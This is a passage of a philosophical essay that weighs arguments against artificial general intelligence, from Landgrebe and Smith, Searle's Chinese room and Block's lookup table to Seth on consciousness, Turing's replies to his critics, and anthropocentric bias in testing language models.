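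This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but it changes the thesis. Landgrebe and Smith now say they do not claim that a complex system's behavior is "uncomputable once known", and that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations and measurements. This is a claim about feasibility, although they still call AGI "mathematically impossible" in their abstract. By contrast, no measurement would help solve the halting problem. Rapaport had already objected that the book shows only a practical impossibility, and Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding this in the 2026 paper.

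They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict the open environment around it. That's true, but AGI doesn't require more than one path or a prediction of the environment. A human chemist's brain also follows only one path, and she can't predict her environment either. A simulation that did chemistry as well as she does would be just as useful.

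### Universal approximation

Another reply is based on a theorem about neural networks that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. They proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error greater than zero, some network with a single layer of units between its input and output stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region.

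A network can approximate a simple curve by adding up steps. Each unit can be set so that its output jumps steeply from 0 to 1 at a chosen point, like a stair. Adding many units together, each scaled to a chosen height, gives a staircase of almost any shape. A staircase of 100 equal stairs stays within 0.01 of a line that climbs from 0 to 1, and more stairs bring it closer. The optimist concludes that if intelligent behavior is a function from situations to responses, then some network has it.

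Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. They are right, and a transformer likewise does not necessarily learn every function it can represent. They also say that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas living systems face changing situations, and that there may be no stable function to approximate.

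A function can still model a person who answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, because its input can be the person's whole history, including Monday's answer. A chatbot already works this way on a small scale, since its reply depends on the entire conversation so far. A lifetime of experience is long, but it is a finite input. If the person's response is partly random, the function can give probabilities instead of a single response.

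Simon thinks Landgrebe and Smith sometimes treat the theorem as if it showed that neural networks are weak because they only fit curves. He considers a tool that can fit any continuous curve a remarkable achievement. Both sides agree on what the theorem proves, however. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith accept that capacity "is not the bottleneck", so they and Simon still disagree only about whether anyone can find the right network.

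### Does AGI need a model of the brain?

If AGI required an emulated brain, Landgrebe and Smith would have a strong practical case. But their own definition of AGI includes any AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do, and it doesn't specify how the AI must do so. They say they consider other strategies and reject them all.

Rapaport separates simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also works in the same way. For example, two programs can both alphabetize a list of names, one by swapping neighbors and the other by sorting each half and merging them. Each simulates the other without emulating it. AGI needs at most a simulation, and it doesn't have to simulate any particular person, since its ability only has to fall somewhere in the human range. Rapaport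 compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

Simon draws a comparison with the SP-1200, a drum machine from the 1980s. It could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing, so its beats sounded mechanical, but they were still music. A machine might likewise differ from every human being and still be intelligent. To rule this out, the skeptic has to show that the differences matter to intelligence.

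The book does briefly argue that no program could do so, because anything that runs on a computer is a logic system and can adequately model only other logic systems. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it models. He mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. The computer running it is orderly, but often the only way to learn what a pattern will do is to run it.

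Premise 3, that engineers need a model that predicts the system they are building, is also doubtful. Rapaport notes that the book's own examples of things too complex for a full mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, and people build both. Developers also build large neural networks by training and then testing them, although no one has equations that predict a network's output without running the network.

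Evolution is the clearest counterexample, because it produced intelligent brains without a mathematical model. But Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that it produced living tissue, not a program, so evolution doesn't show that a computer can be intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith grant that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. On their view, no adequate model of the brain's surroundings exists, so the brain must do this without one. The deeper problem for their argument is explaining why a computer would then need one. Saying that the brain is not a machine doesn't explain this, because it doesn't identify what the brain does that a program could not.

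Simon thinks the ambiguity of the word "cope" hides a problem with the argument. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then humans don't cope. They pack both sunscreen and an umbrella because they can't be sure of the weather, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, then humans cope, but computers can follow such rules too.

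The book's official definition, which Simon quotes, counts a model as adequate if its errors are irrelevant to its purpose. Rapaport reads the book as demanding a perfect model, which is a little unfair, at least to that definition. But the definition also makes the book's case harder to prove. If the purpose is to perform as well as a person, the model may make as many mistakes as a person does, and Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no model can get even that close.

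They think so because an approximate model drifts away from reality exponentially fast. This matters for long forecasts, but much less for an agent that keeps looking. A driver, for example, predicts the traffic only a second or two ahead, then looks again and corrects herself before the errors have had time to grow, and a computer with a camera can do the same.

### Uses that no list contains

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, do name something that they think organisms do and programs cannot. It involves affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. Organisms keep finding new ones. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, stuff it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. The argument runs as follows:

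1. General intelligence requires the ability to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow from another. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts, but knowing that it holds down paper doesn't tell anyone that its corners will crack a nut.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects and properties.
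4. So no algorithm can find a truly new use, and AGI is impossible on a Turing machine.

The second premise is plausible, but the third is true only in a sense that doesn't support the conclusion. A program that writes English has a fixed set of letters, but those letters can spell out uses for an engine block that nobody has thought of. Roli and colleagues reply that this is mere recombination, like building with Lego bricks, whereas a person can also cut the bricks up and tape them together. But one can describe the cut and taped bricks in letters too. The nerves from the eye to the brain also send a limited range of signals, yet people still see new things.

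Roli and colleagues consider the objection that neural networks form categories that no programmer listed. They answer that designers still choose the training data and the measure of success. That is true, but evolution likewise determined which senses and drives a crow is born with, and crows are among their examples of animals that improvise. They also consider the objection that chess programs surprise their makers, and reply that even a surprising move follows from the program. But if physics is computable, a person's insights also follow from the state of the brain and its surroundings. The reply therefore counts against machines only if organisms are not computable, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

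The only outside replies are brief and appear on the forum LessWrong. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one person asks why a system that learns would need a list of uses at all. Another responds to the claim that an AI's actions, unlike an organism's, don't arise from the history of its internal organization. A language model's weights result from everything it has trained on, so this history seems to be just memory, which such models have.

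Roli and colleagues also claim that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around in dark rooms until he found each light switch. This was a reasonable example in 2022, before AI systems had produced proofs like that of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roli and colleagues allow that machines may "mimic" creativity, but the validity of a proof does not depend on how it was found.

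The argument does not rest on a theorem. Roli and colleagues liken it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but *A third transition in science?*, which defends the same position, says that the two are not parallel and that a formal proof should not be expected. Such a proof would have to use set theory to show that set theory does not apply.

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, support the claim by arguing that the universe is non-ergodic, meaning that most complex things will never exist. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. If every particle in the universe had made a new one every 10⁻⁴³ seconds (roughly the Planck time) since the Big Bang, only about 10¹⁴⁰ would exist by now. But a space of possibilities can be easy to describe and search even when it is far too large to visit in full, as in chess.

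The last part of the case is that programs have no goals of their own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things can set their own goals because they build and maintain themselves, which algorithms do not. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) adds that organisms pick out what is relevant to them in a way that no algorithm fully captures. Roli and colleagues include setting one's own goals in their definition of general intelligence, so for them a machine that cannot do this is not an AGI. On the ordinary definition, such a machine could still be an AGI, because it could do a chemist's work with goals given by whoever asks for the work. Roli and colleagues accept that computers may one day have "quite impressive and general abilities".

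## Computation, simulation and understanding

Roli and colleagues think computers will never have goals of their own, and John Searle thought they would never understand anything, however well they performed. Searle's argument is the best-known objection to strong AI, the idea that a program can give a computer a mind.

### The Chinese room

When people hear a story in which a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying, they infer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't in the story. In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that could also answer questions about what such stories left out, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers said that these programs literally understood the stories.

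In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined carrying out a computer program by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are information about restaurants, a story and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because the program would give it nothing that he doesn't have.

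The argument behind the story, which Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, restates briefly, has three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form is not the same as content, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind.

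Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the answers are perfect, so his conclusion sets no limit on what machines can do. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Because the thought experiment begins with flawless performance, it also can't support a skeptic's prediction that a machine without understanding will sooner or later make mistakes that a person would not.

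Searle calls premise 3 a logical truth. It is certainly true of a program written on paper, but a running program is a physical process and can have properties that the text lacks, just as an orchestra playing a score makes sound though the score itself does not. Searle would answer that the sound comes from the instruments. The same program can run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and some small stones, and he thinks these would obviously understand nothing.

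Searle's answer works if understanding depends on what a system is made of, as the sound of an instrument does. But understanding may be more like a tune, which is the same on a flute and a piano, as functionalists think. On their view, what makes something a belief or a pain is what causes it and what it causes, not its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes functionalism as the view that Searle's argument aims to refute.

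### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system does. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle replies that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be part of him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

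That doesn't follow, since a bus doesn't understand English even when some of its passengers do. Chalmers thinks the room contains two separate organizations of causes and effects, one in the man's brain and one among the marks on paper. He compares it to a computer running two programs at once, and would expect two minds there.

Searle's better point is that the only reason to believe in the second mind is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that a stomach also takes things in, transforms them and puts something out, and nobody thinks it understands. A functionalist can reply that a stomach has the wrong organization, but this is not evidence that the right organization would be enough for understanding.

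Searle's story also relies on an intuition about a case that nobody can really picture. A man doing one operation a second would need about 3,500 years to complete the computation that the small Llama model Sikka and Sikka tested performs for one short prompt. It is hard to be confident about what would or wouldn't be going on in such a system just from imagining a man with slips of paper.

The robot reply is that the program needs a body. If the computer is in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for hamburgers will have some connection to hamburgers. Searle notes that this concedes his main point, since the program is no longer enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The concession is real, but engineers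 can easily attach a camera. The rest of his answer has the same weakness as before, because he infers that the robot understands nothing just because the man inside doesn't.

Searle believed that machines could think, because he regarded brains as machines. He held that the brain produces understanding through its particular chemistry and biology, much as a gland produces milk, and that an artifact with the same causal powers would understand too. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have minds, which makes it harder to charge him with simply favoring biological material.

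### Does a wall run a word processor?

By 1990 Searle thought he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument by assuming that computers manipulate symbols. A computer contains voltages, which count as zeros and ones only because people treat them that way. Whether something is a symbol depends on how people use it, unlike a physical property such as mass. In the same way, a rock of the right shape functions as a chair only if somebody uses it as one.

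If computing is only a matter of labels, then almost anything computes, and the question of whether the brain is a computer has no interesting answer. Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the structure of the program.

Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) examines in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. A simple machine might just alternate between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so one can label its states during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 as A, B, A, B, A, B, A, with one label for each minute. Under these labels, the rock has done what the machine does.

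Chalmers objects that this matches only a single run of the program. The machine that determines whether the number of strokes in a row is even or odd also alternates between two states as it reads. If the row had been shorter, the machine would have reached the blank sooner, written its answer and stopped, while the rock would have carried on as before. To implement a program, a system must be structured so that it would go into the right next state from any of the program's states, given any input.

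Even this is not strict enough, because a system that produces the right outputs and keeps a record of all its inputs can pass, given suitable labels, whatever else happens inside it. Chalmers therefore also requires that the separate parts of the program's state, such as the squares of a Turing machine's tape, correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and that these parts affect one another as the program specifies. A system can still pass without running the program if every part records the state of every other part at each step. But even with only three parts, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. The definition does exclude walls, though Chalmers admits that it wrongly counts these enormous systems as implementations.

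Searle anticipated this kind of answer. He granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but said the labels would still depend on an observer. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends the same position and discusses what it calls the AND/OR problem. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if high voltage means 1 and "or" if high voltage means 0, and nothing in the circuit determines which interpretation is correct.

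Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that such labels are up to the observer, but point out that relabeling a circuit does not change how it behaves. In the example, three of the four combinations of inputs produce one voltage and the fourth produces the other, whatever anyone calls the voltages. In a circuit that detects whether its two inputs differ, the split is two and two, so no choice of labels can make the circuits equivalent. Ma and Kanai argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on features that survive every relabeling and on how the parts constrain one another. Unlike a choice of label, a prediction about those constraints can be wrong, and one can test it by changing one part and observing the others.

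This is a good answer to the claim that computation exists only relative to an observer, but it doesn't refute premise 3. Searle never denied that computers and brains have real causal patterns, and he can still deny that a pattern amounts to meaning. Ma and Kanai say that their conditions are necessary for consciousness, not sufficient, and Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the job.

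Making consciousness depend on what would have happened also raises a puzzle, which Chalmers credits to Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection that a machine isn't using at the moment. Everything that actually happens inside the machine stays the same, but some of what would have happened under other inputs changes. Could this alter what the machine is experiencing now? Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against Chalmers from a weaker version of Putnam's claim. In this version, any open physical system matches the steps of one run of a program over a limited time. Chalmers can accept the weaker claim, since matching a single run is not enough to implement a program, but he says that Maudlin's puzzle needs much fuller treatment.

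The puzzle doesn't arise for abilities, because everyone agrees that they depend on what would happen under other inputs. A device that displays "48" whatever keys one presses can't multiply, even though it gives the right answer for 6 × 8. It also doesn't matter to the user whether the calculation is "really" in the machine. Searle himself wrote that for "practical, commercial purposes" it makes no difference that a computer isn't literally following rules.

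### The lookup table

Imagine a program with a table of every possible text of 1,000 characters, written with 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks). Beside each text is a sensible reply that a person thought of in advance. The program looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply beside it. Maudlin used such a table in 2026 against Chen and colleagues, who argue that AI already has human-level intelligence.

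For 1,000 characters, which is only about a minute or two of talk, with 30 choices for each character, the table has 30¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry per atom, the table would need the atoms of about 10¹³⁹⁷ universes.

The classic version is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His machine stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of them. It could pass any test of that length, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his play is theirs.

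Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and he concludes that it depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from human minds, and he excludes only methods like the lookup table's. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behavior is at fault, not its inner processes. But most functionalists can accept Block's verdict because they care about internal organization, and Ma and Kanai explicitly rule out lookup tables because a table has no set of parts that constrain one another.

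Nobody could build the table, but that doesn't affect Block's own argument, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent just meant being able to give sensible replies, then anything with that ability would have to be intelligent, including a machine too big for the universe. The definition is therefore wrong if even one possible machine could give sensible replies without being intelligent.

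Even a language model with a trillion adjustable numbers could hold only a tiny fraction of a lookup table containing a reply to every possible 1,000-character text. If the model can reply sensibly to nearly any text of that length, it must work out most of its replies from patterns that apply to many texts. Good conversation over a wide enough range is therefore strong evidence that a machine isn't using a lookup table. It isn't evidence against Searle's argument, since the man in the Chinese room may be following an efficient program.

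Short conversations are much weaker evidence. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a limited table combined with tricks like these might do as well as most people in a real test. That was a reasonable worry about an hour of small talk, but tables and tricks are a much less plausible explanation for a program producing a new mathematical proof.

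An impossibly large table that covered enough tasks would still be an AGI, but one with no mind at all.

### Simulated storms and living brains

Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But some simulations actually do what they simulate. Rapaport gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. The music may be bad, but the program has still written music. A reader discussing *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a simulated calculator really adds.

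A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulation of adding does add. The comparison with the storm therefore assumes that understanding is more like being wet than like adding, which functionalists deny. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) puts their position well: "The word 'simulation' does not decide the matter." For most intellectual work, a simulation clearly produces real results. For example, a simulated mathematician's proof is a proof that anyone can check.

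Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has made the most prominent recent case that consciousness is more like a storm, which a computer can simulate without creating a real one. His essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) separates intelligence, which is about doing things, from consciousness, which is about what it is like to be something. He thinks AI systems are arguably intelligent already and will get smarter, but he doubts they will be conscious because he suspects consciousness depends on being alive.

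Seth's main reason is that software can be separated from hardware in a computer but not in a brain. The same program can run on many machines, whereas a neuron's signaling can't be separated from the chemistry that keeps it alive. Computation and life also differ in how they depend on time. An algorithm stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, while living things must constantly work to hold off decay, and experience seems to flow continuously.

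These are real differences, but it is less clear that consciousness depends on them. A heart's pumping also depends on its metabolism, yet a mechanical pump can move blood. Seth could answer that pumping is a kind of doing and consciousness is not, but he would then need another reason to connect consciousness with metabolism. Johannes Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* adds that most of the properties Seth appeals to might not be unique to living things. Seth's 2025 journal article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, calls artificial consciousness unlikely on the current path but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

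Seth also disputes a popular argument for functionalism, most closely associated with Chalmers. If a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with silicon parts that responded to every input just as the originals did, the person would behave exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that consciousness would disappear along the way. Seth replies that no such parts are possible. Some neurons, for instance, apparently fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too.

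That doesn't seem to follow. A silicon part could calculate when the neuron would have fired and fire then, without producing any waste. It would sometimes get the timing wrong, and Seth can say that an imperfect copy might lose whatever consciousness depends on. Abilities depend less on exact timing, because a chemist whose neurons fired at slightly different moments could still do chemistry.

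## Human exceptionalism and what skeptics are accused of

Rapaport only hinted that skeptics believe in some special human ability. Other critics say outright that skeptics want humans to be special, and Chen and colleagues made a version of this charge in 2026. The charge is hard to assess because "human exceptionalism" can mean several beliefs, and a person can hold one without the others.

### Three beliefs under one name

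Some people believe that humans have a mental power no machine could have, such as mathematical insight that goes beyond any set of rules. Some believe that humans matter more morally than anything else. And some believe that human thinking is the standard for all thinking, so anything that works differently thinks badly or not at all.

One way to separate these beliefs is to ask what each implies about three cases. The first is an alien that evolved on another planet and builds spaceships. The second is an octopus, which is good at puzzles and has most of its nerve cells in its arms. The third is a human brain kept alive in a vat while a computer sends it the signals a body would send. The table adds a fourth view, that only living tissue can think, which people often confuse with exceptionalism.

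| Belief | Intelligent alien | Octopus | Human brain in a vat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans have the special power | lacks it | lacks it | has it |
| Humans matter more morally | matters less than a person | matters less than a person | matters as much as anyone |
| Human thinking is the measure | thinks only as far as it resembles us | hardly thinks | thinks |
| Only living tissue can think | can think | can think | can think |

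The alien is the most useful test. Suppose a skeptic says that no computer could understand arithmetic, but grants that the alien could. She believes that humans have a power machines lack, but not that humans are exceptional. She may simply favor biological material, which octopuses have as well as people. A skeptic who thinks that thought requires a living body might even doubt that the brain in the vat can think, although it is human.

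The moral belief that humans come first implies nothing about what machines can do. A father who would rescue his daughter from a fire before a chess computer can still think the computer plays better chess. Many people who expect AGI fear it because they put humans first. Humanism, in the usual sense of a concern for human freedom and welfare, doesn't imply any limit on machines either. A humanist may want people to stay in charge of machines that are cleverer than they are.

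Using humans as the measure of thinking can distort judgments about machines, sometimes in the machines' favor. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) complain that people have long treated their own way of thinking as "the acme of intelligence", and propose a test that contains no human exam questions. The test gives a model a sequence of digits and asks for the next ones, or for a short rule that generates the whole sequence. Language models looked worse without the human yardstick. As the sequences became more complex, the models tended to repeat the sequence itself instead of giving a rule. The researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well on the test either.

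### Turing and the intellectuals

Turing began accusing his opponents of pride soon after the first computers were built. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) traces the accusation through Turing's talks and papers in every year from 1947 to 1951. In the earliest, a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing said that the people working with a new computer would divide into masters, who planned its programs, and servants, who fed it punched cards. He predicted that the computer would eventually take over both jobs, unless the masters refused to let it. In that case, they would surround their work with mystery and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish".

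In a 1948 report, Alan Turing listed five objections to intelligent machinery. One is an unwillingness to admit that "mankind can have any rivals in intellectual power". He thought this was as common among intellectuals as among other people, and added that intellectuals "have more to lose". Another is the religious belief that building such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after the Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Turing called these two objections, but not the other three, "purely emotional" and said they did not need refuting.

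Both reappear in his 1950 paper. The religious objection, as he states it, is that God gave immortal souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so only humans can think. This is the purest form of the belief in a special human power. Turing rejected this objection entirely but replied in theological terms. He argued that God could give an elephant a soul if He saw fit, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine.

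Turing called the other one the "heads in the sand" objection. He attributed it to an imaginary opponent who thinks the consequences of machines thinking "would be too dreadful", so we had better hope they can't. Turing thought the argument too flimsy to refute. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and joked that it might be sought in the transmigration of souls. But he included himself among those who have this feeling, which he said "affects most of us who think about it at all". He treated the objection based on Gödel's theorem separately and answered it on its merits.

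In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme in May 1951, Alan Turing said that if machines became more intelligent than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if we could still switch them off. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which nobody disputes in theory but nobody worries about, because we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He noted that speakers on the subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate, and said that he had no such comfort to offer.

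In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk broadcast on a discussion program from the BBC's Manchester studio, Alan Turing predicted great opposition to intelligent machines from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job". He thought they were probably wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

Turing was making two accusations, one of vanity about the human species and the other of professional self-interest. The two don't always go together. A translator may fear for her job without thinking that humans are special, and she would be less afraid if she were sure that they were.

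Historians have mostly taken the self-interest part lightly. Jack Copeland called Turing's predictions of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff", and Diane Proudfoot heard "gentle mockery" of people who panicked about them. Gonçalves reads the predictions as serious satire of intellectuals who protect their own privileges. Turing was working at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1946 when its director, a grandson of Charles Darwin, told *The Times* that the new machines "will in no way replace thought". In practice this meant that computers would replace clerks but not professors. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted professors to face the same displacement. Turing hoped that individual owners would bring up machines like children, which would spread power more evenly.

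Turing repeatedly singles out intellectuals or "masters", which is strong evidence that they were his target. There is less evidence that he hoped to spread power among people. In the "Heretical Theory" talk, the machines eventually take control, which fits poorly with that hope. And if humans feel humbled as a species, that includes the clerks as well as the intellectuals.

### Jefferson and the sonnet

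Turing admitted that hardly anyone states the "heads in the sand" argument openly, but some of his opponents came close. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who worked on computers, told a newspaper in 1946 that the fashion for decrying human reason "is a path which leads straight to Nazism". Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, takes this as a warning that belief in thinking machines would help authoritarian regimes.

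Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Turing's university in Manchester, made a fuller case in *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949. Jefferson said that likening thought to the working of a machine suits "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and erodes religious beliefs that hold society together. The Cold War was under way, and he probably meant communist dogmas. These are reasons to wish that minds were not machines, or to avoid saying in public that they are, but they are not evidence about whether minds are machines.

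But Jefferson also had an argument. He would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it.

*The Times* reported the lecture under the headline "No Mind For Mechanical Man" and asked Turing for a reply. He saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with people in every intellectual field, including writing sonnets. He added that the comparison was a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. A Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, then wrote to the paper urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's program.

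Turing gave his considered answer in the 1950 paper. He argued that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that Jefferson thinks is to be Jefferson. People get around this difficulty through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners also already ask questions to find out whether a student understands a poem or has learned it like a parrot. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The machine rejects "a spring day" because it wouldn't scan. It accepts that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

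A machine that kept up its answers in an oral exam on poetry would plainly be able to discuss poetry, but the exam couldn't settle whether it felt anything. Jefferson had asked for both the ability and the feeling. He could have lost the argument about ability and still held his position on feeling, which is roughly what Searle and Seth later did with better arguments.

The two men met again in January 1952, in a BBC discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing told a friend afterwards that Jefferson had been "rather disappointing". By then Turing was facing prosecution for sex with a man. He had spent five years explaining why his opponents believed what they did, and in the same letter he worried that people would treat his own views that way, reasoning that Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, therefore machines do not think.

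### Copernicus, Darwin and the next step

A popular version of the charge appeals to history. People once believed that the Earth was the center of the universe, and Copernicus showed that it wasn't. They believed that God had created them separately from the animals, and Darwin showed that they descended from animals. Now they believe that no machine can think as they do. This belief flatters them as the other two did, so it will probably be proved wrong too.

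Turing used part of this argument when he noted that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible against Copernicus, including the verse in which the sun stands still for Joshua. He meant only that theological arguments have a poor record. Much earlier, the novelist Samuel Butler, whom Turing admired, had linked Darwin to machines in *Erewhon* (1872), where machines evolve as animals do and threaten to displace their makers. Butler meant this partly as a satire on Darwin, but readers have also taken it as a forecast.

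Two cases are a small sample, and whoever tells the story chose them because they fit. The record looks more mixed when it includes beliefs in human distinctiveness that have survived. Nobody has found another animal that writes or does algebra, and nobody has found life on another planet, let alone intelligent life.

Copernicus corrected a belief about where people live, and Darwin corrected one about their ancestry. Neither discovery was about what a computer can do. Darwin's is more relevant because it makes it much less plausible that human thought depends on anything supernatural. But a natural process is not necessarily computable. Penrose, for example, accepts evolution and also thinks the brain does something no computer can.

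The difference between organisms and computers may also be larger than the difference between humans and other animals. Turing himself thought the difference "between the typical animate and the inanimate" was the greater one, and said he would have found the religious objection to thinking machines more convincing if it had classed animals with people. Someone could therefore accept everything Darwin showed and still see a gap between organisms and computers.

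Turing warned skeptics against this type of reasoning, and his warning applies at least as much to an argument from two historical cases. He said that people have seen thousands of machines, all of them clumsy and limited to one purpose, and conclude that machines must be like that. In the same way, he said, English children might conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

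If someone denies that machines could think only because it seems obvious, the series gives them a reason for doubt, since equally obvious beliefs about humanity's place have turned out to be false. It has no force against an argument with stated premises, because the history of astronomy can't show which premise is wrong. A better series for the optimist would list tasks that people said no computer would ever do, such as finding deep new proofs. Those cases are at least about abilities, although they too leave out whatever computers still can't do.

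### Two biases in testing machines

Turing's charge is about what people want to be true, which is difficult to check. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe a bias that readers can find in a research paper without guessing at anyone's motives. They call reasoning biased when it lacks adequate justification. Anthropocentric bias is therefore judging a language model by human standards without a good reason, and so failing to recognize real abilities that differ from ours. A researcher can do this without holding any of the three beliefs called human exceptionalism.

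Millière and Rathkopf start by distinguishing performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under fair conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having competence because of panic. Psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study language models readily conclude from a bad result that the ability is missing, but don't conclude from a good result that it is present.

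One of the two biases, which they call auxiliary oversight, is overlooking an incidental obstacle that made a model fail. In the sentence "The keys that the man by the cabinets is holding are rusty," a reader has to match "are" with "keys" and "is" with "man", and ignore the cabinets. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on difficult sentences of this kind, with nested clauses, and the people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences with no explanation of the task. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2024 and gave the models a few worked examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

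Lampinen's experiment is convincing because he removed the obstacle and the failure went away. Without such a check, a model's admirers could blame any failure on the test, much as van Rooij and colleagues could explain away any success. It also isn't always clear which obstacles are incidental to the ability being tested. In another study, models solved puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but did worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly, and that counting is not part of reasoning by analogy. That may be right, but a person who failed the puzzles because they couldn't count along a row of letters would get little credit for their reasoning.

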